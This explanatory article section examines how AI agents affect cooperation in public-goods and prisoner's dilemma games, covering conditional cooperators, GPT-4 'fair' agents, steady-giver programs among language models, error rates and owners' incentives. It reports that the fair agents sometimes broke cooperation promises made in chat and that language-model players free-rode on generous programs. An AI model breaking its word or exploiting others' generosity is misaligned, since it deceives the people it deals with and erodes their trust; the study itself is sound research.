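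### People who follow the average

The players in these models copy whoever earns the most. People in experiments behave differently, and many are conditional cooperators, who cooperate when others do. For them, an agent that always gives can be more useful than one that returns cooperation.

The table shows how much each of three people gives alongside different fourth members. As before, the three people start at 10 tokens and then give 90 percent of the others' average. The copying agent also starts at 10 tokens, then gives the people's average from the previous round.

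| Fourth member | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always gives 20 | 10 | 12 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Agent that copies the people | 10 | 9 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| Another person like them | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Agent that always gives 0 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The copying agent barely slows the decline in cooperation, because it cooperates less when the people do. The generous agent leads them to cooperate more. These people don't calculate what a token earns them, so they don't respond to the incentive that a copying agent creates.

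Experiments with people have had mixed results. Generous bots raised giving in Suri and Watts's networks, where nobody knew they were bots, but in Shirado and Christakis's networks neither generous bots nor copying bots stopped the decline in cooperation. There may have been too few copying bots. Each was linked to one person, and a player with five human neighbours and one bot would pay 30 cents to cooperate with all six and get 10 cents back from the bot. By Fu and colleagues' formula, tit-for-tat agents would need to make up 40 percent of such a player's neighbours, but one bot in six neighbours is only about 17 percent.

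People may also take advantage of agents they can rely on. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment in which groups of six had to collect enough money to avoid the risk of losing what they had kept. In some groups, three of the six members were agents of a kind that had already proved successful. These mixed groups collected enough no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more, which suggests that they left some of the contributing to the agents.

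### Fair agents with human partners

Wang, Song and colleagues have run the largest test so far, with people, of agents designed to return cooperation. Students in China chatted with each new partner before playing a prisoner's dilemma. The preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), gives the payoffs and the agents' instructions. Two cooperators earned 70 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10.

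All the agents ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short description of their character. The selfish agent was described as caring only about its own payoff, the cooperative agent as wanting to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, and the fair agent as putting itself first but also valuing fairness and its partner's payoff.

The table shows how much less people cooperated with each kind of agent than people in human pairs did with each other.

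| Agent | Gap when people knew the partner was a machine | Gap when the partner could be either |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.11 standard deviations (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) |
| Cooperative | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Selfish | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The fair agents clearly did better than the other two, but the data do not rule out a small machine penalty. With 144 people in each condition, the 95 percent confidence interval for the labelled fair agents is from about 0.34 standard deviations less cooperation to 0.12 more. The penalty Dvorak and colleagues measured in their prisoner's dilemma, about 0.14, is well inside that range.

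All the gaps were smaller when the partner could be either a human or a machine. Labeling a generous agent as a machine may make people less willing to cooperate with it. But people in the human pairs had also been told that their partner might be a machine, which could have narrowed the gaps by making them less cooperative.

The experiment doesn't test the copying mechanism in the models. Both players chose at the same time and never met again, so a fair agent had no way to reward or punish its partner's choice. A person who cared only about money would have defected against all three agents. The fair agents must have affected people's choices through something else, such as their sense of fairness or their beliefs about what others do.

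The survey answers suggest that people's beliefs about others help explain the results. People paired with fair agents expected 0.65 standard deviations more cooperation from the other participants than people in human pairs did. Some people paired with cooperative agents expected others to exploit the agents, while some expected them to cooperate in return. People paired with fair agents cooperated no more than people in human pairs, despite their higher expectations. They seem to have felt less bound by a norm when their partner was a machine.

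Fair agents usually agreed to cooperate in the chat and occasionally broke the agreement. Across the three kinds of agent, human cooperation was highest where agents broke a few promises and lowest where they broke many. Wang and colleagues describe these links as correlations, and the links aren't a good reason to build an agent that breaks promises on purpose. Cooperative agents kept their word, fair ones mostly did and selfish ones often didn't, so the pattern may only reflect other differences between the three kinds. Meeting several defectors might also have made an agent more cautious and so more likely to break its promises. Experts who read the agents' reasoning thought that the fair ones broke promises mainly to avoid being exploited or ending up with an unequal payoff.

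The fair agents' success may not carry over to a lasting group, where people could learn an agent's habits and the agent could respond to theirs. It also may not carry over to other countries, since people in some cultures are more willing to exploit cooperative machines than people in others.

### Steady givers among language models

A group of AI agents might also need protection from free riding. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* tested whether one or two programs that always give everything could keep up cooperation in groups of ten. The other members ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They started with 10 tokens and in each of ten rounds chose what share of their current wealth to contribute. The return on contributions was 0.3.

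Without a steady giver, the models contributed about 55 percent at first, and their estimated contribution rate then fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One steady giver almost stopped the fall, and with two, the models' contributions rose by about 1.2 points per round. These figures exclude what the steady-giver programs contributed. Showing the models what each member had contributed slowed the decline about as much as one steady giver did.

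The models did not become more trusting when the group included two programs that always gave everything. They underestimated the others' contributions more and gave less relative to what they expected. The paper's explanation is that the models were free riding on a safety net. But part of the effect may be arithmetic. If the eight models give 50 percent each, the two programs raise the average that each model sees from 50 to 61 percent. A model that hadn't changed would then look more pessimistic and less generous by comparison.

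After the tenth round, each model played one more round with nine strangers and no steady givers. It kept only a summary of the beliefs it had formed. Models from groups with steady givers generally contributed no more in this round than models from other groups. GPT-4.1 was an exception, giving about 2 tokens more out of 10 when it had played with two steady givers and could see individual contributions. Only six games had this combination, so the result needs repeating.

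This result does not prove that the cooperation was fake, because a conditional cooperator would also have good reason to give less after leaving a generous group for a one-off game with strangers. The benefit of a cooperative partner also faded within a few rounds among Harrell and Traeger's human participants. In practice, a steady giver has to stay in the group for the benefit to last.

### Mistakes and owners

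Hintze and Adami's agents always see correctly what the central player does. Suppose instead that an agent misreads a choice with probability e and then does the opposite of what the person did. Cooperating now raises the chance that the agent cooperates by only 1 − 2e, and the threshold becomes

(k + 1)/(ρk(1 − 2e) + 1)

When one of a person's four neighbours is an agent, an error rate of 10 percent raises the threshold from 2.5 to 2.8, and a rate of 25 percent raises it to 3.3. At 50 percent, the threshold returns to 5 because the agent's behaviour no longer depends on the person's.

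Mistakes do more damage if people retaliate. An agent that wrongly sees a defection withholds its contribution, the person withholds in return, and the agent then copies that real defection. Fu and colleagues also simulated language-model agents that were slow to punish and quick to return cooperation, which should shorten such feuds. But a more forgiving agent gives people less reason to cooperate.

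People also need to notice that the agent responds to them. The simulated players had 10,000 generations to discover that cooperating benefited them, whereas a team may have a few weeks. Telling people the agent's rule would help if they believe it.

Finally, someone has to want to use such an agent. In the four-player game, an owner whose agent gives 20 tokens instead of nothing loses 12 tokens per round. Each extra token the three people give in response returns 0.4 to the owner, so they would have to give 10 more each to cover the loss. If people match a fixed share of the average they see, the owner of a generous agent eventually comes out ahead only when that share is above 75 percent.

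The average student in Fischbacher and Gächter's Zurich experiment responded much less than that. If people responded like this student, a generous agent would eventually raise each person's contribution by about 4 tokens, which would return less than 5 tokens to the agent's owner. The owner would earn about 7 tokens more per round by making the agent a free rider.

Some owners will choose cooperation anyway, as people did when they programmed agents in a study by Terrucha and colleagues. But in that game, everyone risked losing their money if the group fell short of its target. Without that risk, a far-sighted owner would need another reason to give up those 7 tokens. A fine of slightly more than 7 tokens would be enough.
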